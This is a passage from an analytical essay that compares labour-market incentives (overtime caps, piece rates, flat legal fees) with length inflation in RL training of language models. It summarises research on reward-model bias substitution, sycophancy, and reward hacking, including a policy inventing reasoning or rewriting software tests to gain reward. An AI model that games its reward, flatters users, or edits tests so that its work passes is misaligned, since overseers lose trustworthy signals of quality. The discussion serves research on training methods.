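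iCOMPARE randomly assigned 63 training programmes in internal medicine to the standard rules or to flexible ones. As *Assessment of Inpatient Time Allocation Among First-Year Internal Medicine Residents* explains, the flexible rules set no limit on the length of a first-year resident's shift and required no time off between shifts. Residents in the two groups were about equally satisfied with the balance between their education and their work, according to a summary in *Pediatric resident’s perception of night float system compared to 24 hours system*. The same summary notes that the researchers did not measure actual hours under the flexible rules. If those programmes kept their shifts much as they had been, the trial would find little difference whatever the effect of long shifts.

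These trials show that limiting shifts did patients little or no harm. They are weaker evidence about rat races, in which people choose long hours to impress others, because hospitals set the residents' shifts.

### Overtime in Japan and South Korea

Japan's limit on overtime is a closer test, since Japanese employees can win promotion by working late. Before 2019, employers could exceed the official limits by adding a clause to their agreement with staff. Since April 2019, the law has capped overtime at 45 hours a month and 360 hours a year. In exceptional circumstances, firms and their staff can agree to up to 720 hours a year. Small firms had an extra year to comply, and the law exempts managers and some researchers.

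*The Impact of Overtime Limits on Firms and Workers* (Burdin, Kambayashi and Kato, 2026) studies the cap as a possible remedy for a rat race. It compares workplaces where many people had exceeded the new limit with workplaces where few had. Payroll records show that the cap reduced paid overtime by 5 hours a month, or 25%. Total working hours fell by only about 2%, and monthly pay by 1.4%.

Payroll records don't include unpaid work, so the economists also used surveys of workers. Men replaced part of the lost overtime with unpaid hours, while women did not. This fits a prediction of the economists' model, in which effort brings both wages and a better career. A cap on paid overtime removes the wages for the extra hours, but someone who hopes for promotion still has a reason to work them.

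Women in the affected workplaces also became more likely to hold career-track jobs. In the two-type example, a cap helps the people who find long hours hardest. In Japan, these are often women with family responsibilities, whose ability may be no lower than anyone else's. If firms had been treating overtime as a sign of commitment, some of the information the cap removed was about who had to be home in the evening.

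In *Can Capping Overtime Improve Worker Welfare?*, Kawaguchi and Ogawa (2026) followed about 45,000 workers from 2015 to 2023. People who had averaged at least 47 hours a week before the reform worked less after it, and their annual earnings barely fell. They reported fewer tasks, less fatigue, and no loss of opportunities to develop their skills. Some took second jobs. If the lost hours had been very productive, earnings would probably have fallen more, though pay is only an indirect measure of what people produce.

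Burdin and colleagues found that women's satisfaction with life and leisure rose by 7 to 11%, but men's did not. Kawaguchi and Ogawa found better health but no clear gain in overall well-being. Japan's government has since proposed easing the limits, but only one employee in ten wants to work more, according to *Despite Proposed Government Reform, Few Japanese Employees Want to Work Longer Hours*.

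When South Korea lowered its cap on working hours, some employees began working longer, as low types do in the two-type example. In July 2018, the legal maximum for large firms fell from 68 hours a week to 52. Carcillo, Hijzen and Thewissen (2023), in *The Limitations of Overtime Limits to Reduce Long Working Hours*, compared these firms with slightly smaller ones that the law did not yet cover. The share of employees working more than 52 hours fell by 1.3 percentage points, a tenth of its earlier level. The share working between 41 and 52 hours rose by 4.7 points, mostly because fewer people worked exactly 40. Average hours hardly changed. In the example, low types work longer because the cap lets them pass for high types. Carcillo and colleagues suggest a simpler explanation for South Korea, that firms gave the work to other employees.

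### Hard limits, penalties and rescaled scores

Developers can impose a hard limit on length during training by giving no credit to answers that exceed it. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, tested this on mathematics with a verifiable reward. On the 500 problems of MATH500, a limit of about 4,000 tokens cut the average answer from 5,788 tokens to 1,438, while accuracy fell only from 87.2% to 86.5%. On harder problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the same limit reduced accuracy from 41.0% to 32.5%. The model had been using nearly 13,000 tokens on those problems and evidently needed many of them.

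A per-token penalty has no sharp cut-off. It subtracts an amount proportional to length:

$$\text{score} - \lambda \times \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The trouble is that a policy can earn points just by being brief. Li and colleagues instead divide the score by an amount that grows with length, a method they call group relative reward rescaling:

$$\frac{\text{score}}{1 + \alpha \times \dfrac{\text{length of the answer}}{\text{average length in the group}}}$$

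Suppose the average answer in a group has 200 tokens, and the policy shortens one answer from 400 tokens to 100 without changing its quality. Under a penalty of 0.1 points per 100 tokens, the answer's score rises by 0.3 whether the answer is good or bad. Under rescaling with α at one third, a good answer with an original score of 0.9 rises from 0.54 to 0.77, a bad answer with an original score of 0.1 rises only from 0.06 to 0.09, and an answer with an original score of zero gains nothing.

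Rescaling therefore makes each extra token reduce the reward for a good answer by more than it reduces the reward for a bad one. This is the reverse of the single-crossing condition. It would be a strange choice for an employer that relied on long hours to identify its best workers, but it makes sense for a developer who already has a score for quality. The score must not be negative, however, because dividing a negative score by a larger number brings it closer to zero, and the policy would gain by lengthening its worst answers.

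### A penalty that made a model less accurate

Singhal and colleagues' early penalties on length either stopped a policy from learning or made its answers worse. Lamparth and colleagues used a similar penalty in a newer setting. Their training succeeded, and they measured much more than length. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model against a Skywork reward model, using GRPO with four answers to each prompt. They set the penalty at 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens and ran each version four times.

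They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, and on 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA. The trivia questions had no answer choices, and the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| | Before training | No penalty | 4 points per 100 tokens | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens per answer | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
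| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| How often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The stronger penalty lowered the policy's accuracy on trivia by 15 percentage points and made it slightly more confident. Training without the penalty changed neither figure much, so the penalty caused both changes, not RLHF in general. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would still consider the stronger penalty a success.

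Lamparth and colleagues call this bias substitution. A reward model gives higher scores for many features besides quality, and penalising one of them makes the others a relatively easier way to score well. Japanese men who replaced paid overtime with unpaid overtime were responding to a similar change in incentives.

A model penalised for length could plausibly gain reward by sounding confident instead. A phrase such as "I'm not certain, but" uses up tokens, and reward models tend to give cautious answers lower scores even when they are correct, so a length penalty adds another incentive to leave the phrase out. Many other features could also substitute for length. Lamparth and colleagues cite an audit of the same reward model, in which it favoured 10 of 17 features that a language model acting as a judge judged undesirable, including three spaces between words and an invented quotation from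 a named official.

The evidence for substitution is weaker than the evidence for harm. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Dropping cautious phrases would explain the higher confidence, but it doesn't obviously explain why the policy got more trivia questions wrong. The researchers didn't test whether the reward model favoured confidence in the policy's new answers. They also didn't count refusals, which would lower accuracy even if the policy had lost no knowledge.

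The size of the harm is also uncertain. With the stronger penalty, the margin of error for trivia accuracy runs from 29% to 52%. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts. It also limited answers to 256 tokens during training, so even the policy without a penalty had little room to write more. Because the penalty was added to a hard limit, its effects might differ for a policy whose answers had doubled in length.

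Sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, was another possible substitute. The researchers collected 14,375 replies from eight language models to people on Reddit whom other users had judged to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the prompt, replies that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so penalising length could encourage agreement. The training experiment showed no clear sign of this. When a user questioned a correct answer, the policy abandoned it 58% of the time without a length penalty and 60% with the stronger penalty.

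### Why a fixed test can't certify a correction

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can guarantee that a correction has worked, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. This is because the outcome depends partly on the language model that the developer later trains.

Suppose a reward model adds up length, confidence and quality with equal weight, and a correction removes length from the sum. The three features are unrelated in the test answers, but they may be related in the answers of the developer's starting model. If the starting model's confident answers tend to be short, the reward for length was holding confidence down, and removing it lets confidence rise. If its long answers tend to be better, the reward for length was also improving quality, and that benefit is lost.

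The table adapts the example in their proof. It applies the same correction to four starting models and assumes that β is 1, that each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that training reaches its optimum.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
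| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Better quality, but another bias grows |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and the test answers are identical in all four rows, so any score based on them is identical too. Adding more test questions, or a separate set for confidence, wouldn't help. (The formal definition of substitution counts any change in another unwanted feature, even a reduction, so the label doesn't always mean that a bias has grown.)

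The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a fixed test can still be informative. Lamparth and colleagues cite a study of ten reward models in which accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with performance in best-of-N and 0.61 with performance in reinforcement learning. A developer can make the test more informative by using answers from the model that training will start from. Giving more weight to the answers that training would favour then provides an estimate of the result, though a poor one if training leads to answers that the starting model hardly ever writes.

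A second theorem shows that researchers can tell the four results apart if they measure quality and every relevant bias in the policy's answers, with and without the correction. In practice, they have to decide which biases to measure, and the guarantee doesn't extend to any they leave out. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with at least two different starting models. They reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases like these and found none that reported enough to establish success. In twelve, researchers showed that a trained policy's answers had improved but didn't check what else had changed.

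Their re-test of two published corrections shows that a correction can weaken the link between length and score across a whole dataset without weakening it among answers to the same prompt. They applied Huang and colleagues' post-hoc calibration to five reward models and used each to choose the best of several answers (best-of-N). Across all AlpacaEval answers, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Among answers to the same prompt, which are the ones best-of-N compares, it rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For one small Skywork model, the correlation went from 0.09 to −0.23, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger preference for short ones.

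This can happen because some questions call for longer answers than others. A trend fitted to all the answers together mixes differences between questions with differences between answers to the same question, and only the second kind affects which answer is chosen. On school mathematics, the calibration made the four newer reward models favor long solutions, which they had barely done before. The accuracy of the solutions chosen by the Allen Institute's model fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

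Fein and colleagues' correction did better, bringing the correlation within prompts closer to zero for all five reward models on AlpacaEval. Lamparth and colleagues used the calibration at its default strength, and adjusting it for each reward model might give better results. They also didn't measure other biases in this re-test, so the failures could be overcorrection without any substitution.

### Two methods that kept answers short at little cost

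In other recent experiments, length looked easy to control. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, against the same Skywork reward model that Lamparth and colleagues used. They tested it on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult chat prompts, with a language model as the judge. Ordinary GRPO raised the score from 77.2 to 90.6 but doubled the average answer length from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With rescaling, the score reached 92.8 and answers averaged 1,178 tokens.

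Rescaling helped a model half that size even more on AlpacaEval. Ordinary GRPO lowered the model's score from 40.1 to 33.9 and made its answers nearly three times as long. Rescaling raised the score to 44.1 and added only about 120 tokens. When the researchers subtracted a length penalty instead, answers quickly became shorter and the reward for quality fell, whatever the size of the penalty.

If α is too large, the penalty discourages the policy's best answers. To avoid this, the researchers imagine an answer with the highest score in its group and average length. They choose the largest α for which, in nearly every group, such an answer would still score at least the group's average after rescaling. This was about 0.33 in their main experiments. When α was 1.0, answers became much shorter but were little better than the starting model's.

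Rescaling also makes the answers in a group compete, because each answer's score depends on the group's average length. A short answer lowers that average, which makes the others look longer. If every answer became half as long, none would score higher, because their lengths relative to the average would be the same. Gao and colleagues' theorem implies that GRPO adds to the pressure in such contests, and the result is something like a rat race towards brevity. The race should stop when answers become so short that they lose points for quality.

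Weng, Bi and colleagues (September 2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, found that rescaling can reverse the direction of training when scores are close together, as they often are on open-ended tasks. The policy then learns to avoid a good answer or to repeat a poor one. In their method, quality alone decides whether an answer becomes more or less likely, and length affects only the size of the change.

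The method first calculates each answer's relative reward from quality alone. It then takes the answers with a positive relative reward and gives a bonus to those shorter than the average length of that set. All other rewards stay the same. The bonus is larger when the answers in the set are close in quality and smaller when one is clearly better.

The table shows both methods applied to a made-up group of four answers. The rescaling uses an α of one third, and Weng and colleagues' method uses their main settings. A positive number means training makes the answer more likely.

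| Score for quality | Tokens | Quality alone | Rescaled scores | Quality plus bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 320 | +0.060 | −0.015 | +0.060 |
| 0.58 | 160 | +0.040 | +0.051 | +0.078 |
| 0.50 | 120 | −0.040 | +0.010 | −0.040 |
| 0.48 | 200 | −0.060 | −0.046 | −0.060 |

Rescaling discourages the best answer because it is long and encourages a below-average one because it is short. It does so even though the group passes Li and colleagues' test for choosing α, since a top-scoring answer of average length would get 0.45 after rescaling, above the group's average of 0.41. With the bonus, training still encourages both good answers but now more strongly encourages the shorter one, which is nearly as good and half as long.

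Weng and colleagues measured how common such reversals are by applying rescaling to stored groups of answers. Rescaling reversed the direction for 11.7% of answers when scores were graded, but for only 0.3% when the researchers reduced every score to pass or fail. This may explain why methods designed for mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, work less well in conversation.

They then trained two language models with each method, choosing settings that made answers about a third shorter than those from training on quality alone. The new method kept 102% of the improvement in quality on one model and 98% on the other, while rescaling kept 76% and 70%. Cancelling only the reversed updates raised rescaling's figure from 76% to 87%, so the reversals account for only part of the loss. The size of the bonus also matters, since the new method kept only 82% with a fixed bonus, which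 also never reverses an update.

These results are less favourable to rescaling than those of Li and colleagues, in which it matched or beat ordinary training. The two teams used different prompts and benchmarks, and Weng and colleagues' token counts include the models' reasoning before the final answer. Researchers also tend to know how to get good results from their own method. But Weng and colleagues tried rescaling at six strengths, and each reduced quality somewhat.

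Neither team reports what happened to confidence, sycophancy or formatting in chat. In Li and colleagues' mathematics experiments, one model answered more AIME problems correctly with rescaling than with ordinary GRPO and used fewer tokens, which is reassuring about accuracy. But that training rewarded correct answers directly, so there was no learned preference for confidence or flattery to exploit. There was such a preference in chat, where both teams relied mainly on language models to judge the answers. A judge with the same preferences as the reward model could miss a new bias or even reward it.

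Weng and colleagues' results hint at this problem. One of their three benchmarks, IFBench, uses instructions that a program can check. Training on quality alone lowered the larger model's IFBench score from 53.0 to 40.1, even as its scores from a language model judge rose sharply. Adding the length bonus lowered the IFBench score slightly further, to 39.0. Nearly all of the drop therefore came from the reward model rather than from controlling length, but an average across the three benchmarks hides it. A policy could keep 98% of its improvement in that average and still follow instructions less well than before training.

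All three teams used the same Skywork reward model, so their methods would be fairly easy to compare directly. Someone could train Lamparth and colleagues' small Llama model once with rescaling and once with the length bonus, cut its answers to 170 tokens each time, and ask the same trivia questions. If accuracy stayed near 56%, the harm would seem to come from subtracting points for length. If it fell towards 41% again, shortening this model's answers would be the likely cause, whatever the method.

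## Judging output instead of effort

Discounts, caps and penalties change how much length counts, but they don't make an evaluator better at judging quality. An employer that could measure what its workers produce would have little reason to count their hours. Some employers have switched from paying for time to paying for results, and the outcome depended on how much of the job they could measure.

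### Piece rates at Safelite

Safelite, a large American company that replaces car windscreens, paid its installers by the hour until 1994. Over the next year and a half it moved them to piece rates, averaging about $20 for each piece of glass they fitted. Lazear (2000), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, found that output per worker rose by 44% and profits rose too.

Installers who worked under both systems produced about 22% more under piece rates, which is the effect of the incentive alone. Much of the rest of the productivity gain came from changes in who worked there, because the new system gave the most productive installers more reason to stay. The order in which the firm moved people to piece rates may also have contributed. (Lazear's 1996 version gives the two figures as 36% and 20%, but these are differences in logarithms, equivalent to 43% and 22%.) Only the incentive effect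 has a close counterpart in reinforcement learning, because training has no equivalent of a worker quitting.

Piece rates suited Safelite unusually well. The firm already tracked each installation with a computer system it had bought mainly to manage its stock. Bad work usually showed up quickly as broken glass, and the firm could trace it to the installer, who had to redo the job unpaid and buy the replacement. Safelite sometimes gave the unpaid repair to a random colleague in the same shop, which gave installers a reason to pressure careless coworkers. Lazear warns that managerial and professional jobs may be less suitable for piece rates.

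Once Safelite paid installers per windscreen, it didn't need to limit the time they spent on each one, because slow work reduced their pay. Paying for output keeps hours down only if the worker loses something by working longer, and a policy in training loses nothing by generating a longer response.

### When only part of the job is measurable

Holmstrom and Milgrom discuss a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, so a bonus for scores may lead teachers to put less effort into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

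Suppose a teacher on a fixed salary already puts some effort into tested skills and some into everything else. Let *x* be any extra effort on tested skills and *y* any extra effort on the rest, which is negative if the teacher cuts back. Suppose these changes cost the teacher

$$\frac{x^2}{2} + \frac{y^2}{2} + c\,xy$$

When *c* is positive, working harder on one part of the job makes the other part more tiring. If the school pays a bonus only for *x*, the teacher will choose *y* = −*cx*, so each extra unit of effort on tested skills takes *c* units away from the rest. If a unit of *x* is worth 1 to the school and a unit of *y* is worth *v*, the best bonus per unit of *x* is

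$$\text{bonus} = 1 - c\,v$$

This is the value of the extra effort on tested skills minus the value of the effort it displaces. The table shows the net gain, which is the value to the school minus the cost to the teacher.

| Effort displaced, *c* | Value of untested effort, *v* | Net gain from a bonus of 1 | Best bonus | Net gain from the best bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 1.50 |
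| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 2 | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, the school should pay a fixed salary even though its test of basic skills is perfectly accurate. In the first row, the two kinds of teaching help each other, so the school should pay more than the tested skills alone are worth. Whether to reward correct answers heavily therefore depends partly on whether training a policy to be more accurate also makes it clearer and more honest, or less so.

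A fixed salary works in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model because people do some work without a bonus. A language model likewise writes reasonable answers before any reinforcement learning. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the other tasks to someone else, with stronger incentives for the first worker. A developer could train a language model heavily on mathematics and only lightly on advice, but the separation would be incomplete because both kinds of training change the same model.

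A field experiment in Chinese factories found the trade-off between quantity and quality that the theory predicts. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2018) offered workers a bonus for quantity and hired inspectors to check quality secretly. Workers whose basic pay was a flat wage produced much more, but quality fell sharply. Those already on piece rates produced only slightly more, with no significant loss of quality, perhaps because they had already shifted most of the attention they were willing to shift from quality to quantity.

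Better supervision can reduce the need for such bonuses. Jackson and Schneider found that managing mechanics more closely raised revenue by 20%, as much as a 10% increase in commission would have. They also found that mechanics gamed performance pay.

Language models seem to face a similar trade-off. Weng and colleagues found a drop in IFBench scores, which suggests that training improved whatever the reward model rewarded at the expense of some ability to follow instructions exactly.

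### Fixed fees for defence lawyers

Replacing hourly pay with a fixed fee removes the reward for long hours, but it doesn't necessarily reward good work. American states pay private lawyers to defend many people who can't afford their own. In 2017, North Carolina switched these lawyers in six counties from hourly pay to a flat fee per case, set so that average pay would stay about the same. *Flat Fee Compensation, Lawyer Incentives, and Case Outcomes in Indigent Criminal Defense* (Lee, 2021) compares these counties with others that kept hourly pay.

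Lawyers on flat fees reported 11% fewer hours per case, closed cases 25% sooner, and were 36% more likely to close a case on the day they first met the client. Some of the hours they cut had evidently been useful, since their clients did worse, mostly because more of them pleaded guilty. The clients' chance of conviction rose by 4.7 percentage points, or 11%, and their chance of going to jail or prison rose by 4.6 points, or 37%.

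South Carolina made a similar change in 2012, with a fee of $900 per case. Schwall (2017), in *A Study of How Different Incentive Systems Can Impact Criminal Defense*, found that reported hours fell by 48%. Part of that drop may be because lawyers stopped exaggerating, but they also spent less time in court, where other people could see them. Sentences and guilty pleas did not change significantly.

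The South Carolina result is weaker evidence about the effect of flat fees alone, because the state also began choosing which lawyers to hire and could drop those who performed badly. That may have offset the weaker incentive to spend time on each case. Schwall's outcome data also mixed these cases with ones in which the client paid the lawyer.

A flat fee rewards a lawyer for closing a case, and a guilty plea closes it quickly. Most states prohibit paying criminal defence lawyers according to the result. A developer who stops a reward model from crediting length takes a similar risk if the model still judges quality poorly. The policy is no longer rewarded for padding, but it also loses any reward it had been getting for useful detail.

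### Ways to check an answer

Developers have several ways to judge an answer more directly. Verifiable rewards, such as software tests, check the result itself. A rubric lists criteria for a particular prompt, each worth some points, and a language model usually does the scoring. Developers can also give a judge a reference answer, or tools such as a search engine and a calculator.

| Method | What it checks | Main cost | What it leaves unmeasured |
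|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable reward | The final result | Obtaining the answers or writing the tests; each check is then cheap | The reasoning, the clarity of the answer and anything the tests omit |
| Rubric | Each criterion on the list | Writing criteria for every prompt and running a judge | Qualities missing from the list and mistakes by the judge |
| Judge with a reference answer | Agreement with the reference | Producing good references and running a judge | The merits of a good answer that differs from the reference |
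| Judge with tools | The facts, sums or code that the judge decides to test | More time and computing for every judgment | Claims the judge doesn't test and questions the tools can't settle |

A verifiable reward gives a lucky guess the same score as a sound solution. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that a policy can also reach the right answer by a shortcut, invent the reasoning, and receive the same reward as one that reasoned carefully. A policy that works with software tools may even be able to rewrite the tests. Safelite's tracking system had fewer such loopholes, because a badly fitted windscreen usually broke.

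Rubrics extend this kind of checking to questions with no single right answer. If someone asks how to remove a red wine stain from a wool jumper, a rubric might give three points for a treatment that is safe for wool, two for a warning about hot water and one for advice to test a hidden patch first. Adding a paragraph on the history of wine would raise the score from a reward model that favours length, but not from this rubric. The paragraph wouldn't lower the rubric score unless the rubric subtracts points for irrelevant text. A policy could also list ten treatments without penalty, which would increase the chance that one of them earns points.

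A judge with a calculator or a reference answer can check whether 1,001 is prime instead of guessing from an answer's length. Neither tool shows how much explanation a reader wants, so a judge biased toward long explanations can still prefer the longer of two correct answers.

### Longer answers despite verifiable rewards

Length inflation persists even with verifiable rewards, which suggests that evaluators' inability to judge quality isn't its only cause. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without first having it imitate worked examples, and the model's answers grew steadily longer during training. Researchers have since reproduced this growth in other models.

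Li and colleagues measured quality and length under both kinds of reward. In conversation, training against a learned reward doubled the length of a policy's answers. For mathematics and programming, they rewarded correct results from a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model that had learned from DeepSeek's longer outputs. The table shows scores, with average token counts in brackets. The last column shows results with their rescaling method.

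| Test | Before training | Ordinary GRPO | GRPO with rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 92.1 (3,994) | 92.1 (5,006) | 94.0 (1,764) |
| AMC 2023 | 89.8 (6,385) | 90.3 (7,256) | 93.0 (3,090) |
| AIME 2024 | 52.4 (13,213) | 57.1 (11,079) | 60.1 (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4 (14,032) | 44.7 (12,540) | 46.9 (8,582) |
| MultiPL-E (programming) | 69.7 (4,121) | 71.1 (4,794) | 70.9 (2,127) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7 (11,496) | 42.4 (10,956) | 41.6 (7,504) |

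With ordinary GRPO, answers grew by 14 to 25% on the three tests where the model already did best, and became shorter on the other three. Answers grew much more in conversation, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The reasoning model already wrote thousands of tokens per problem, whereas the chat model had its reasoning mode turned off, and its answers had more room to grow.

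Much of a reasoning model's output is intermediate work that the user may never read, so its length resembles a lawyer's hours more closely than the length of a finished answer does. A verifiable reward gives no credit for this work itself, but more of it can still raise the average reward if it leads to more correct answers.

### Reasoning that finds more answers

Some of the added length is useful. When Li and colleagues tested a hard limit on length, it made a smaller model less accurate on AIME. They also compared their own method, applied to a 7-billion-parameter model, with several published models that other researchers had trained to be brief. The model with the shortest responses averaged 3,272 tokens on AIME 2024 and scored 49.5, while their method averaged 7,923 tokens and scored 60.1. The briefer model scored 93.2 on MATH500, almost as high as theirs, so the extra reasoning seems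 to matter mainly on hard problems.

Training on harder problems can also make answers longer. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained a model that reads images and text. Its answers became shorter when it trained on science questions, many about charts and diagrams, but grew longer when the researchers added mathematics problems that needed more complex reasoning. The training algorithm was the same both times, so the problems affected how much reasoning was worthwhile.

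Even so, a long chain of reasoning is usually a bad sign. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that longer answers were more likely to be wrong across six mathematics tests, even among answers well short of the length limit. In *FastCuRL* (2025), one small reasoning model's wrong answers averaged 52,629 characters, while its correct answers averaged 21,859. Much of this could be because harder questions take more working and are easier to get wrong.

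*From Where Things Are to What They Are For* (2026) offers a comparison less affected by question difficulty. It tested Qwen3-VL models on questions about physical spaces, with and without reasoning. The models got some questions right without reasoning but wrong with it. On those questions, their reasoning was 12 to 41% longer than average, depending on the model. The questions were within the models' ability, so the long reasoning may have caused some of the mistakes.

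Most of the model's long chains of reasoning are on questions it gets wrong, which is the reverse of a rat race. An evaluator who noticed this could reasonably trust shorter chains more, at least until a developer began to reward brevity and the pattern changed.

Researchers have also read too much into the growth in response length. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote remarks such as "Wait" and checked its own work before reinforcement learning. It did so more often after training, but answers with such remarks were not necessarily more accurate. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) calls response length a superficial measure of reasoning, partly because a model that fails to stop can raise the average length without reasoning better.

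### Growth that comes from the training formula

Another possible cause is how the policy is updated, rather than what the reward measures. GRPO's original formula divides each answer's update by its length, which weakens the penalty on long wrong answers. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* tested the effect of this by comparing the formula with Dr. GRPO on mathematics. Answers grew longer with both methods as reward rose. With the original formula, they kept growing after reward gains slowed. Dr. GRPO largely prevented this continued growth and made wrong answers much shorter in later tests.

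The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length, because Dr. GRPO also stops dividing rewards by the group's standard deviation. Still, one would expect wrong answers to get shorter after removing a formula that penalized long ones too little. The researchers also examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older training algorithm, and found the same division by length in all of them, although PPO's published formula doesn't include it. Some of the growth in length attributed to better reasoning may therefore have come from a detail of the code.

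Other evidence also links longer outputs to wrong answers. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found that a model wrote longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect answers than when trained only on correct ones. *R²PO* (2026) measured the length of answers to 100 school mathematics questions early in training. GRPO left correct answers at 212 tokens and lengthened wrong ones from 281 to 295, an increase of only 5%.

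Liu, Yin and colleagues doubt that the division has much effect in GRPO. Relative rewards in a group add up to zero, so the pressure towards short correct answers roughly balances the pressure towards long wrong ones. This balance breaks down in GSPO, a related algorithm that discards updates for whole answers instead of single tokens. GSPO discards more updates from wrong answers, so the pressure towards short correct answers dominates.

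With the same model, data and reward, answers grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. The researchers then multiplied each answer's update in GSPO by its length, which cancels the division by length. Answers grew longer again, and accuracy on AIME 2024 was up to 6.9% higher than with ordinary GSPO. Correcting the formula shortened answers in one study and lengthened them in the other, and in neither case was the change in length enough to tell whether the reasoning had improved.

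### No charge for tokens

Rewarding a policy only for correct answers gives it no incentive to stop when further reasoning is barely useful. Suppose it gets 60% of problems right with 1,000 tokens, and each further 1,000 tokens halves the number it gets wrong. Its accuracy, and so its reward, keeps rising, to 80% at 2,000 tokens, 90% at 3,000, 95% at 4,000 and 97.5% at 5,000. If the computing and waiting time for 1,000 tokens were worth 3 percentage points of accuracy, it should stop at 4,000, since the next 1,000 would add only 2.5 points.

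By this standard, reasoning can be wasteful even if it makes the policy more accurate, just as the last hours worked in a rat race are wasteful even though they produce something. But a very long chain of reasoning may be worthwhile if the problem is important enough.

Li and colleagues' results suggest that the waste is greatest on easier problems. On MATH500, ordinary GRPO added about 1,000 tokens per answer with no gain in accuracy. Their rescaling method scored higher with about a third as many tokens, so most of the tokens on that test were unnecessary. On the harder AIME 2024, it scored higher with 28% fewer tokens. These are rough lower limits on the waste, because a better method might save more.

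The lack of a length penalty doesn't by itself make answers longer. If every answer in a group is correct, all the relative rewards are zero, so a solution of 5,000 tokens is rewarded the same as one of 500. Something else has to favour longer answers, such as a better chance of being correct or a quirk of the formula.

*Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) shows that, without a length penalty, responses can shrink or grow depending on the reward. With ordinary GRPO, which rewarded only the outcome, a model's responses shrank until they contained almost no reasoning. With the paper's own rubric-based reward, responses grew without limit once the researchers removed the length penalty, and correctness did not improve to match. With the penalty in place, length stayed stable. Judging answers by explicit criteria didn't remove the need to control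 length, at least in this experiment.

A penalty on tokens is easier to set when the reward measures correctness directly, because the developer can compare the tokens saved with the correct answers lost, as in the example above. With a learned reward, a point has no fixed meaning, and a penalty may cancel the useful part of the score along with the length bias.

### Advice and open-ended writing

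Many people use language models for work that is hard to check. Suppose someone asks whether to move an elderly parent into a care home. A judge with a search engine can check the fees and the rules on public funding, and a rubric can require the answer to mention the parent's wishes and the alternatives to a care home. But it may take years to find out whether the advice suits this family, if anyone ever does, and by then nobody will connect the result to a training example.

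In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of a building contractor, the customer can reward punctuality but can't measure, and so can't reward, helpful advice, courtesy or attention to detail. The contractor finds time spent on any of these equally tiring, so even a small bonus for punctuality would lead the contractor to spend all their time on it. If the work is worthless without the other qualities, the customer does best to pay a fixed price. In the care home example, a strong reward for accurate fees could similarly produce an answer full of correct figures that doesn't help the family decide.

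The counterpart of a fixed price would be to train only lightly on such questions and rely mostly on what the model learned by imitating good answers. This limits how much training can improve the advice, but also how far the policy can exploit a poor measure. A developer who wants more improvement needs some kind of score, and the available scores are worse than those in mathematics.

One option is to calculate a reward from the model itself, without a judge or known answer. *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward* (2026) bases the reward on how much training on an answer would change the model. This measure depends on length, so the method corrects it by a factor of $\sqrt{T}$, where *T* is the number of tokens. When the researchers removed the correction, a 3-billion-parameter model wrote longer and longer answers, and its accuracy on two sets of mathematics problems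 fell almost to zero. They could detect the failure because mathematics problems have right answers. If the model had been giving advice, people might have mistaken the longer responses for more thorough ones.

The more common option is a learned reward or a language model judge. Both score an answer from its text, including how thorough and confident it seems, because they have no information about how the advice turned out.
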